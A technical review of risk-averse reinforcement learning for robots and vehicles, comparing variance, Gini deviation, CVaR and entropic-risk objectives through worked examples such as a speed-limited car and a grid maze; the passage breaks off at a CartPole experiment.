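# Risk-averse reinforcement learning as a safeguard for physical deployment, and the evidence that it prevents catastrophic failures

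## Why a high average return can hide rare failures

Risk-averse reinforcement learning trains a controller to accept a lower average score in exchange for steadier results or milder worst cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a program by trial and error so that its average score rises. But a robot or vehicle can have an excellent average and still, on rare occasions, roll over or hit somebody. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, write that real-world use of reinforcement learning in driving, robotics and finance "can lead to catastrophic events", and they propose risk-aware training as a response. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, give the lack of safety assurances as one reason high-stakes industries have been slow to adopt reinforcement learning. Both papers treat the average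 as the wrong thing to train for.

### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever acts, such as the control program of a walking robot, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (joint angles, speeds) and chooses an action (motor torques). A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the current situation. An engineer writes the function that computes the reward, and anything left out of it has no effect on training.

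An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as reaching a goal, falling over or running out of time. The return, written $G$, is the total reward over the episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of an online introduction to the field, distinguishes a plain sum from a discounted one, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

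The discount factor $\gamma$ matters for safety because it reduces the weight of later failures in the return. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a controller with 0.1-second steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, which has an effective horizon of about two seconds. For that controller, a collision ten seconds away counts for 0.6% of its full penalty.

The same policy does not earn the same return every time. Markowitz and colleagues trace the risk to randomness in the environment, to mismatch between training and test conditions, and to policies that themselves choose actions partly at random. So a policy has a whole distribution of returns: some runs go well, most go about as usual, a few go badly. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, build a book-length theory on that distribution. Standard training keeps one number from it, the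 mean, and searches for the policy that makes the mean largest:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[G].$$

The risk-neutral objective is to maximize average return, which is sensible wherever good runs can make up for bad ones. A warehouse arm that occasionally drops a box loses a little throughput, and its owner cares about the average over a million boxes. This reasoning breaks down when one bad run prevents further runs or harms someone who gains nothing from the good ones. Such a run may also barely change the mean. A failure that loses 1,000 points and happens once in 10,000 episodes lowers a walking robot's mean return by a tenth of a point, and a slightly faster gait would more than make up for it.

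Two tools recur throughout the literature, policy gradients and critics. A policy gradient is the direction to change the policy's parameters to increase the objective. The algorithm estimates this direction from sampled runs, takes a small step along it, and repeats. A critic is a second network that predicts the future return from a given state and action, which lets the policy improve without waiting for every run to finish. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean of that return, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, so an algorithm can use it to estimate the worst returns.

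Much of the experimental work uses MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which Google DeepMind's *Overview* describes as a general-purpose physics engine for fast, accurate simulation of jointed structures that touch their surroundings. Researchers train policies in it to move a few standard bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-dimensional runner called the half-cheetah. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause point out in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that these standard tasks are deterministic, so anyone who wants to study risk in them has to add it.

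### Measuring spread and measuring the tail

One of two common ways to account for bad runs is to penalise the spread of returns. Spread is usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance of each run's return from the mean.

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - \mathbb{E}[G])^2\big]$$

A variance-penalised objective maximises $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much mean return a given reduction in variance is worth. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents (2026)* states this objective with $\lambda = \tfrac12$, as a cost to minimise.

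The other way ignores everything except the bad end. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Sort the runs from worst to best, keep the worst tenth (for $\alpha = 0.1$), and average those. In symbols, with $F^{-1}(u)$ standing for the return that a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

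The cut-off return $F^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the value at risk, which marks where the worst fraction of returns begins but does not measure how bad returns get beyond it. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible return as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. Some papers write 0.9 for what is here $\alpha = 0.1$.

Variance and CVaR can rank policies differently, because an unexpectedly good run increases the variance but does not affect the worst tenth of runs, which CVaR measures. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic (2026)* favors variance for manufacturing and process control, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want one interpretable setting. Penalizing variance is reasonable when a part can be defective by being too large or too small, but less obviously right for a vehicle, where an unusually good trip is not a problem.

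### The speed-limit car

Armengol Urpí and colleagues use a toy task small enough to check by hand. A car on a straight line starts from rest and must cover 2.5 units. At each step of 0.1 time units, the policy picks an acceleration between −1 and 1. Each step subtracts 10 points, and reaching the goal adds 370. Each step above the speed limit of 1 has a 0.2 probability of subtracting another 25 points. They describe this penalty as representing the risk of a crash or a speeding fine.

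If the policy holds full throttle, the car's speed after $n$ steps is $0.1n$ and its distance is $0.005n^2$. It has travelled 2.42 units after 22 steps and 2.645 after 23, so it arrives on step 23. Its speed first exceeds 1 after step 11, so 12 steps begin above the limit. The paper's table lists 24 steps, 13 of them risky, but the arithmetic below uses 23 and 12 because those counts reproduce the published returns. Using 24 and 13 would give a mean of 65.

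Without penalties the run is worth $370 - 230 = 140$. The expected penalty is $12 \times 0.2 \times 25 = 60$. The mean return is therefore 80. Individual runs depend on how many of the 12 draws go against the car, and that number follows a binomial distribution:

| Penalties in the run | Return | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 115 | 20.6% |
| 2 | 90 | 28.3% |
| 3 | 65 | 23.6% |
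| 4 | 40 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 15 | 5.3% |
| 6 | −10 | 1.6% |
| 7 or more | −35 or lower | 0.4% |

Runs with five or more penalties make up 7.26% of the total, and their average return is 6.75. To fill up the worst tenth takes another 2.74% from the runs with exactly four penalties, which return 40. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.0726 \times 6.75 + 0.0274 \times 40}{0.1} \approx 16.$$

Splitting the four-penalty runs like this affects the result. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warn that definitions which agree for smooth distributions can give different values when the distribution has jumps. Here, averaging every run that returns 40 or less would give 28, while averaging only the runs below 40 would give about 7.

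The experiment matches the hand calculation closely. A risk-neutral algorithm learned to hold full throttle, with a mean of 79.8 and a worst-tenth mean of 15.6. Armengol Urpí and colleagues' algorithm, which uses a distributional critic to train directly on the worst tenth, learned to level off below the speed limit. It took about 33 steps and scored 48.0 on both measures. The two means are equal because a car that stays under the limit faces no random penalties.

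Judged by the mean, then, full throttle wins by 80 to 48. Judged by the worst tenth, it loses by 16 to 48. The variance also condemns it: the full-throttle returns have a variance of 1,200, against zero for a car that repeats the same cautious run, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.027 reverses the ranking. But some 44% of that 1,200 comes from runs that did better than average. (A large enough penalty would make a risk-neutral driver slow down too.)

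A risk-averse objective can still produce reckless driving if the algorithm estimates the tail poorly. A third algorithm in the same experiment also targeted the worst tenth of returns, yet it ended up at full throttle, with a worst-tenth mean of 15.8. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that returns follow a bell curve, which led it to underestimate their variance. The bell shape alone cannot fully explain this, because a bell curve with the correct mean and variance puts the worst-tenth mean at about 19, still far below 48. To prefer full throttle on these grounds, the algorithm would have needed an estimated standard deviation below about 18, when the true one is about 35.

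### What the car leaves out

For physical machines, a catastrophic failure is a rare event whose harm is large or cannot be undone, such as a rollover, a fall that breaks the robot, or a collision with a person. The penalty in the car task has few of these features. At least one penalty occurs in 93% of full-throttle runs, and the car drives on undamaged to collect its 370 points at the goal. The worst tenth of runs are those with four or more penalties. The penalty seems much more like a speeding fine than a crash. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also use a random penalty in the half-cheetah task, where a deduction for running too fast represents "the rare but catastrophic event of the robot breaking", though the simulated robot keeps running unharmed.

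A toy task can reasonably aim only to show the mechanism, since a learner that can weigh frequent small losses might weigh rare large ones in the same way. Whether it does depends on a second distinction, between two kinds of uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin and a Swahili word to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, even after studying many tosses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Somebody who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may feel just as unsure as they would about the coin, but can look the word up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the boundary depends on what one can measure, since two classes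 that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available. Similarly, a robot's wheel slips may stop looking random after someone fits a sensor that detects wet floor.

The car's penalties are aleatoric, so even a driver who knows that their probability is exactly 0.2 cannot predict whether the next step will bring a 25-point penalty. The learner's initial uncertainty about that probability is epistemic, but it soon becomes small because every fast run provides a dozen more samples. Variance and CVaR, computed from training returns, describe aleatoric risk well.

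Risk-averse methods are much less able to account for dangers that never occurred in training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman relay a case from Varshney and Alemzadeh, in which the driver of a self-driving car died in a crash, the first such death after 130 million miles of testing. Varshney and Alemzadeh attribute the failure to extremely rare circumstances and stress the importance of epistemic uncertainty. Before the crash, the record contained no driver deaths, so an average over the worst tenth of those miles, or even the worst thousandth, would not have included one. Of the sources of risk that Markowitz and colleagues list, the mismatch between training and test conditions mostly involves dangers absent from training, and it is the source that a machine leaving the laboratory is most likely to meet.

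In the speed-limit task, the designers knew the hazard in advance and wrote it into the reward, and the learner encountered it on nearly every fast run. Under those conditions, a car trained to maximize its average return over the worst tenth of runs, rather than over all runs, kept to the limit. This result leaves open whether the same training protects a physical machine.

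## The case for penalising variation in return

The argument for penalising variation starts from accidents in the physical world and leads to an extra term in the training objective. Granados and Pacheco warn of catastrophic events and, in the next sentence, define risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as maximising a measure of performance that includes a penalty for the variability of the return. (Their own objective is the entropic risk measure, which is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance when risk aversion is mild.) In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) start from collisions in autonomous driving and huge losses in portfolio management, then ask how best to restrict the spread of returns. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) opens in the same way.

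The argument starts from the premise that a machine acting in the world can do great harm, and concludes that training should penalise variation in return. This conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a policy which occasionally causes a disaster earns more variable returns than one that does not.

That is often true, and variance registers it strongly. Take again the failure that loses 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes and so lowers the mean by only 0.1. If all other episodes return the same amount, it raises the variance by

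$$p(1-p)L^2 = 0.0001 \times 0.9999 \times 1000^2 \approx 100.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the variance-penalised objective falls by about 20 points, so a slightly faster gait can no longer make up for the failure. But a robot can have the same variance of 100 without any disasters, for example if its return is always 10 points above or below its mean, or if it gains an extra 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes.

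In some applications, inconsistency is itself the problem. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of warehouse robots, which have to perform consistently. That is a good reason to penalise variation in return, but it has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

### Training on the mean minus the variance

To train on $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$ with policy gradients, an algorithm needs the gradient of the variance with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. Since $\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - (\mathbb{E}[G])^2$,

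$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Var}(G) = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G].$$

For a sampled run with return $R$, let $\omega$ be the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ over its steps. This is the direction in $\theta$ that most increases the probability of the actions taken in that run. The average of $R\,\omega$ over many runs estimates $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G]$, and the average of $R^2\omega$ estimates $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G^2]$.

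The last term is hard to estimate because it multiplies two expectations. If the algorithm takes both factors from the same run, it gets $R \times R\,\omega = R^2\omega$, which is a biased estimate. The whole expression then becomes $R^2\omega - 2R^2\omega = -R^2\omega$, so the squared term has the wrong sign. An unbiased estimate needs two independent samples, one for the mean and one for its gradient, which is called double sampling. Luo and colleagues collect a batch of episodes and use half of it for each factor. They point out that this is no obstacle when an algorithm can sample unlimited episodes. A physical robot can collect only a limited number because each episode takes time and causes wear.

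Others have tried to avoid needing the second sample. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) keep running estimates of the mean and variance and update them faster than the policy, so that the estimates are nearly current whenever the policy changes. They penalise only variance above a tolerance the user sets. They demonstrate the method on a portfolio-management problem.

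Even with perfect estimates, an objective that penalises variance is hard to optimise. Luo and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a policy piece by piece, because a better continuation from any state makes the whole run better on average. This no longer holds with a variance penalty, because after a lucky start, a worse continuation can bring the total return closer to the mean and so improve the objective.

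### Squared returns in a small maze

Luo and colleagues' main practical objection to variance is that squaring returns makes training sensitive to the size of the rewards. They demonstrate this in a six-by-six grid maze, where the agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches the goal. The short route crosses a red cell that gives a reward of −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so its average is −1, like any other cell. A longer route avoids the red cell and gives the same return every time, though that return is slightly lower than the short route's average.

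Direct mean-variance training with double sampling did well at finding the longer route when the reward at the goal was 20. When Luo and colleagues raised the reward to 40, the same method no longer reached the goal, even though the increase adds the same 20 points to every successful run and so does not change the variance of each route. The 2012 method of Tamar and colleagues did not reach the goal with either reward.

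The longer route takes ten moves before the goal, so its return rises from 10 to 30 and its squared return from 100 to 900. In the exact gradient, the extra amounts in $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G^2]$ and $2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G]$ cancel. In an estimate from 50 episodes they cancel only roughly, and the remaining noise grows with the squared returns.

This seems to be partly a fault of the estimators rather than of variance itself. Luo and colleagues note that variance also equals half the expected squared gap between the returns of two independent runs. Differentiating that form gives the expected value of $\omega_1 (R_1 - R_2)^2$, which doesn't change when both returns get the same bonus. But using gaps would probably not solve the whole problem. In their 2025 paper, they also tried semi-variance, which squares distances from the mean instead of raw returns, and its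 gradients in a similar maze were again far noisier than those of measures that do not square. Early in training, one run may wander until time runs out and return about −100 while another finds the goal and returns 10, which makes the squared gap about 12,100.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the mean by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$, so the same $\lambda$ may select a different policy. An engineer can correct for this by dividing $\lambda$ by $c$, but a value that worked for one reward function is no guide to the right value for another.

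### Penalising variation from step to step

Zhang and colleagues avoid squared returns by penalising a different quantity, which Bisi and colleagues introduced in 2020: the variance of the reward at a single step. Let $R$ now stand for the reward at a randomly chosen step of the policy's behaviour, with earlier steps more likely in line with the discount factor. The objective is $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. A bound ties it to the return:

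$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 10,000 times the per-step variance, so it limits the variance of the return only loosely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy with the least per-step variance may not have the least variance in return. They defend using per-step variance instead, arguing that it is easier to optimise.

Their method, mean-variance policy iteration, alternates between two steps. It first measures the average per-step reward of the current policy and calls it $y$. Then it trains the policy with any ordinary, risk-neutral algorithm on a modified reward,

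$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y,$$

and repeats. The modification comes from the identity $x^2 = \max_y (2xy - y^2)$, which replaces the awkward squared mean with a number that stays fixed while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if each step finds its exact optimum, the objective never gets worse from one round to the next. The attraction is that advances in ordinary reinforcement learning carry over directly.

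Luo and colleagues object that rewards can vary widely from step to step within a perfectly predictable run. On the longer route through the maze, the agent collects ten rewards of −1 and then the goal reward. If the goal pays 10, the mean of the eleven rewards is 0 and their variance is $(10 \times 1 + 100)/11 = 10$. If it pays 20, the variance is about 36.4. The variance of the return is zero in both cases. A penalty on per-step variance would likewise penalise a delivery robot for arriving if it earns most of its reward on arrival.

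The modified reward can even make the goal something to avoid. Luo and colleagues work through an untrained agent with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, which wanders for 100 steps and returns about −95, so that $y \approx -0.095$. A goal reward of 20 becomes

$$20 - 0.2 \times 400 + 2 \times 0.2 \times 20 \times (-0.095) \approx -61.$$

Taking the longer route directly to the goal then returns about −70, which is still better than wandering. A goal reward of 40 becomes about −281, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal until time runs out. These totals keep the ordinary steps at −1; modifying those too changes the numbers slightly but not the ranking. In the paper's experiment, the method found the longer route at a goal reward of 20 but failed at 40.

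### Gini deviation

The replacement that Luo and colleagues propose is Gini deviation, which the statistician Corrado Gini described in 1912. It is half the expected gap between the returns of two independent runs:

$$D(G) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|G_1 - G_2|.$$

Variance has the same form with the gap squared. Without the square, doubling every reward only doubles the Gini deviation, so $\lambda$ keeps its meaning when the units change. The numbers are also much smaller. For a run that crosses the maze's red cell once, the variance is 156.8 and the Gini deviation is 6.72. (Both papers also state that variance is at least $\sqrt3$ times Gini deviation. This should read standard deviation: for returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.083 and $\sqrt3$ times the Gini deviation is 0.289.)

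Differentiating an expected absolute gap looks awkward, so Luo and colleagues use an equivalent formula based on quantiles. With $F^{-1}(u)$ again standing for the return that a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed,

$$D(G) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,(2u - 1)\,du.$$

This multiplies the worst return by −1, the median by 0 and the best by +1, and averages everything in between on the same sliding scale. From it they derive the gradient

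$$\nabla_\theta D(G) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log f(G) \int_G^b \big(2F(t) - 1\big)\,dt\right],$$

where $f$ is the density of returns, $F$ is the fraction of runs at or below a given return, and $b$ is an upper bound on returns.

To estimate this, the algorithm runs $n$ episodes and sorts their returns from worst to best, $R_1 \le \dots \le R_n$. It uses the sorted list as a stand-in for $F$ and the best return as a stand-in for $b$. Run $i$ then gets the weight

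$$\eta_i = \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} \Big(\frac{2j}{n} - 1\Big)\big(R_{j+1} - R_j\big),$$

and the gradient estimate is $-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \eta_i\,\omega_i$. The algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times this from the ordinary policy gradient for the mean.

Differentiating the expected gap gives the expected value of $\omega_1 |R_1 - R_2|$, so each run counts in proportion to its average distance in return from the others. A step that reduces Gini deviation therefore makes the policy less likely to repeat runs whose returns are far above or far below the rest.

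The 2023 estimate is slightly biased. In 2025, Luo and colleagues gave an unbiased estimate that compares each episode with all the others in the batch, so it doesn't need a second batch. Both versions need many episodes for each update, which the 2023 paper lists as the method's main limitation.

In the maze, Gini training found the longer route at both goal rewards, which is good evidence that the gradient is steadier. But because Gini deviation doesn't square differences in return, it penalises rare disasters much less than variance does. The failure that loses 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes raises the variance by 100 but raises the Gini deviation by only $p(1-p)L \approx 0.1$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the mean-Gini objective falls by 0.12 points, hardly more than the 0.1-point fall in the mean alone.

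### When the better policy has the wider spread

The middle step of the argument fails when spread comes from good runs. Suppose policy A always returns 10, while policy B returns 10 or 30 with equal chance. B never does worse than A, and half the time it does much better. But B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 100. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the variance-penalised objective gives

$$\text{A: } 10 - 0.2 \times 0 = 10, \qquad \text{B: } 20 - 0.2 \times 100 = 0,$$

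so training would select A. Any $\lambda$ above 0.1 has the same effect.

A single delivery robot could face this choice. Under policy B, it would earn 10 for each delivery and another 20 when the lift happens to be waiting, which is half the time. It could turn B into A by standing in front of the open lift until the bonus lapses, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ this would raise its score on the training objective.

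Luo and colleagues distinguish risk measures, such as CVaR, from measures of variability, such as variance and Gini deviation. A coherent risk measure has to be monotone, which means that if one policy's return is at least as high as another's in every circumstance, the measure must not rate it as riskier. Most measures of variability are not monotone. Their defining property is that adding a constant to every return does not change them. A robot that falls over in every run can therefore have zero spread in its returns, so that only the mean term in the objective reflects the falls.

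A measure that is not monotone can still give a monotone objective once the mean is added back, and Gini deviation does this if $\lambda$ is small enough. Putting its quantile form into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda D(G) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\big[1 - \lambda(2u-1)\big]\,du.$$

The bracket is the weight on the return at quantile $u$, and it falls from $1 + \lambda$ for the worst run to $1 - \lambda$ for the best. As long as $\lambda \le 1$, no weight is negative, so improving any part of the distribution never lowers the objective. At $\lambda = 1$, the objective equals the expected return of the worse of two independent runs. B's Gini deviation is 5, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ B scores 19, well above A.

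When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the best runs start to count against the policy. Luo and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.2$ in the maze, which gives negative weight to the best twelfth of runs. At that setting, a policy that returns 10 in 95% of runs and 30 in the other 5% scores $11 - 1.2 \times 0.95 = 9.86$, which is lower than policy A's score. The maze result probably does not depend on this negative weight, since at $\lambda = 1$ the penalty for the red cell is already 6.7 points and the detour returns only slightly less than the short route. But neither paper gives 1 as a limit, and an engineer who tunes $\lambda$ by trial could easily exceed it.

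The same limit explains why Gini deviation responds so little to rare disasters. With $\lambda \le 1$, no outcome can get more than twice the weight it has in the mean.

Spread and bad outcomes can also come apart in less contrived settings. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, from September 2026, tests a variance penalty on a simulated production line for superconducting wire. The simulation rests on a model fitted to 58,240 real sensor measurements, with random noise that grows as the heater settings approach their limits or change abruptly. The paper reports both the spread of returns and the mean of the worst tenth, over 400 runs for each penalty weight:

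| Penalty weight | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

The smallest penalty cut the standard deviation by a quarter but did not change the result for the worst tenth of runs. The largest penalty gave the best result for the worst tenth and the highest mean of any penalised policy, although its spread was 65% wider than the narrowest. The paper treats this setting as over-penalised, which makes sense for a manufacturer who wants uniform wire, but someone worried about bad runs would choose it. The worst tenth contains only 40 runs, so some of the difference between the last three rows may be chance.

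The method also shows that a "variance penalty" can be only loosely related to variance. Earlier methods train a second critic to predict the variance of the return. This one avoids the second critic by measuring how unstable the first critic's estimates are, based either on how much they have changed during training or on how much ten copies disagree when each learns from a random half of the steps. But a critic's estimates can settle on the correct mean while returns still vary as much as before. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stays bounded, and the paper acknowledges that the resulting policy may differ from the one that true variance would select. In the production-line simulation, the substitute still reduced spread by up to 63%.

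### Counting only the shortfalls

Defenders of variability penalties can reply that the penalty need not apply to unusually high returns. Luo and colleagues include several one-sided measures. Semi-variance averages squared distances from the mean but counts only runs below it, and semi-deviation is its square root. CVaR deviation is the mean return minus the mean of the worst fraction of runs, $\mathbb{E}[G] - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)$.

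The reply works for only some of these measures. Semi-variance still has the problem, because good runs raise the mean from which it measures shortfalls. Policy B's mean is 20, so its ordinary runs at 10 count as 10 points short, even though A never does better than 10. B's semi-variance is 50, so B scores the same as A at $\lambda = 0.2$ and lower at any higher $\lambda$.

The table below compares the penalties on both examples used so far. The third column lists the positive values of $\lambda$ at which improving some runs can never lower the score. The last column shows how many points the objective drops at $\lambda = 0.2$ because of the failure that loses 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes.

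| Penalty | B's score at λ = 0.2 (A scores 10) | Safe values of λ | Points lost to the rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 | none | 20.1 |
| Semi-variance | 10 | none | 20.1 |
| Standard deviation | 18 | none | 2.1 |
| Semi-deviation | 18.6 | up to 1 | 2.1 |
| Gini deviation | 19 | up to 1 | 0.12 |
| CVaR deviation, α = 0.1 | 18 | up to 1 | 0.28 |

Semi-deviation looks like the best compromise on these two examples. At moderate settings it never penalises improvement, and the rare failure raises it about seventeen times as much as it raises Gini deviation. However, the figures in the last column apply only when all other runs are identical. If ordinary returns already vary, the same failure adds less to semi-deviation, because the square root shrinks the increase.

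They also assume that the algorithm has data on the failure. If a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes and each batch has 50 episodes, as in the maze, about one batch in 200 would contain it. In the other batches, every one of these penalties would be zero. When the failure did appear, a variance penalty would produce one enormous update, the instability that led Luo and colleagues to drop the square.

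CVaR deviation takes the reply furthest. Subtracting $\lambda$ times it from the mean leaves

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G),$$

a weighted average of the ordinary objective and the mean of the worst runs. At $\lambda = 1$ the first term vanishes. What began as a penalty on variation is then simply CVaR, and variation among the better runs no longer affects the objective at all.

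## Exponential utility and its numerical problems

The entropic risk measure scores a policy by averaging the exponential of its return and converting the result back into points:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big].$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the objective risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the mean return. The score is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return valued the same as the policy's uncertain return. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to maximise it over a sequence of decisions. For processes of finite length, they used value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. For endless processes, they used policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

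When $\beta$ is small, the measure is close to a variance penalty. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] = 1 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[G^2] + \dots$$

Applying $\log(1+x) = x - x^2/2 + \dots$ and dividing by $\beta$ leaves

$$J_\beta = \mathbb{E}[G] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G) + O(\beta^2).$$

So mild risk aversion amounts to a variance penalty with $\lambda = -\beta/2$, and the general case for penalising variation carries over. But unlike that penalty, the full measure is monotone, so it never gives a lower score to a policy whose return is always at least as high. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) list monotonicity among the measure's basic properties in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*. Policy B, which returns 10 or 30 with equal chance, lost to policy A's constant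 10 under a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$. The entropic measure with the matching $\beta = -0.4$ scores B at 11.7 and A at 10.

### A one-in-a-hundred loss

Suppose a policy returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 8.9 and its variance about 120. At $\beta = -0.01$,

$$J_{-0.01} = -100\,\log\big(0.99\,e^{-0.1} + 0.01\,e^{1}\big) \approx 8.0.$$

At $\beta = -0.1$ the second exponential becomes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the value falls to about −54.

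| β | Entropic value | Mean + (β/2) × variance | Share of the average due to the bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.1% |
| −0.01 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 2.9% |
| −0.1 | −54 | 2.9 | 99.8% |
| −1 | −95 | −51 | almost 100% |

The last column also describes training, because the gradient of $J_\beta$ weights each run in proportion to $e^{\beta G}$. At $\beta = -0.1$, the policy therefore learns almost entirely from the one run in a hundred that went wrong. The effect is even more extreme for the failure that loses 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ subtracted 20 points for that failure. The entropic measure subtracts 977 points at the matching $\beta = -0.4$, 116 at $\beta = -0.01$, and only 0.17 at $\beta = -0.001$.

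An engineer therefore has to tune $\beta$ to the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by 10 turns the returns in the example into 1 and −10. At $\beta = -0.1$ the value is then 0.80, barely below the mean of 0.89, although the robot's behavior hasn't changed. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) describe this dependence on scale and the difficulty of interpreting $\beta$ as the two main obstacles to using the measure in practice.

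Estimating the value from samples is also hard. A batch of 50 episodes has a 60% chance of containing no −100, and the estimate from such a batch is 10 for any $\beta$. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Expectation* that taking the logarithm of a sample average gives an optimistic bias when $\beta$ is negative.

### Why the recursion survives

Most reinforcement learning relies on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the immediate reward and the value of the next situation. The exponential preserves this structure because it turns a sum of rewards into a product. If $Z(s,a)$ is the expected value of $e^{\beta \times \text{future return}}$ after action $a$ in state $s$, then

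$$Z(s,a) = e^{\beta r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Z(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build their algorithms on this form. Reward already earned multiplies every option by the same factor, so it cannot change which option is best, as it can under a variance penalty.

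Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, without discounting, the mean and the exponential utilities are the only objectives that step-by-step recursion can optimise exactly, among those that vary continuously with the distribution of returns. This limit holds even with a distributional critic.

With discounting, the recursion no longer holds for a fixed $\beta$, because a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which shrinks the effective risk parameter to $\beta\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this parameter falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps, so the best policy may depend on the time as well as the state. Many algorithms instead keep $\beta$ fixed and apply the risk measure at each step, which is a different objective. Jonnalagadda's group shows that the gap between the two objectives shrinks in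 proportion to $|\beta|$.

### Learning the exponentiated value

The obvious way to use the exponential Bellman equation is to train a network to output $Z$ directly, by reducing the squared difference between $Z(s,a)$ and $e^{\beta r} Z(s')$. Granados and Pacheco tested this on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point per step. They trained for 200,000 steps at each of four values of $\beta$ (−1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1).

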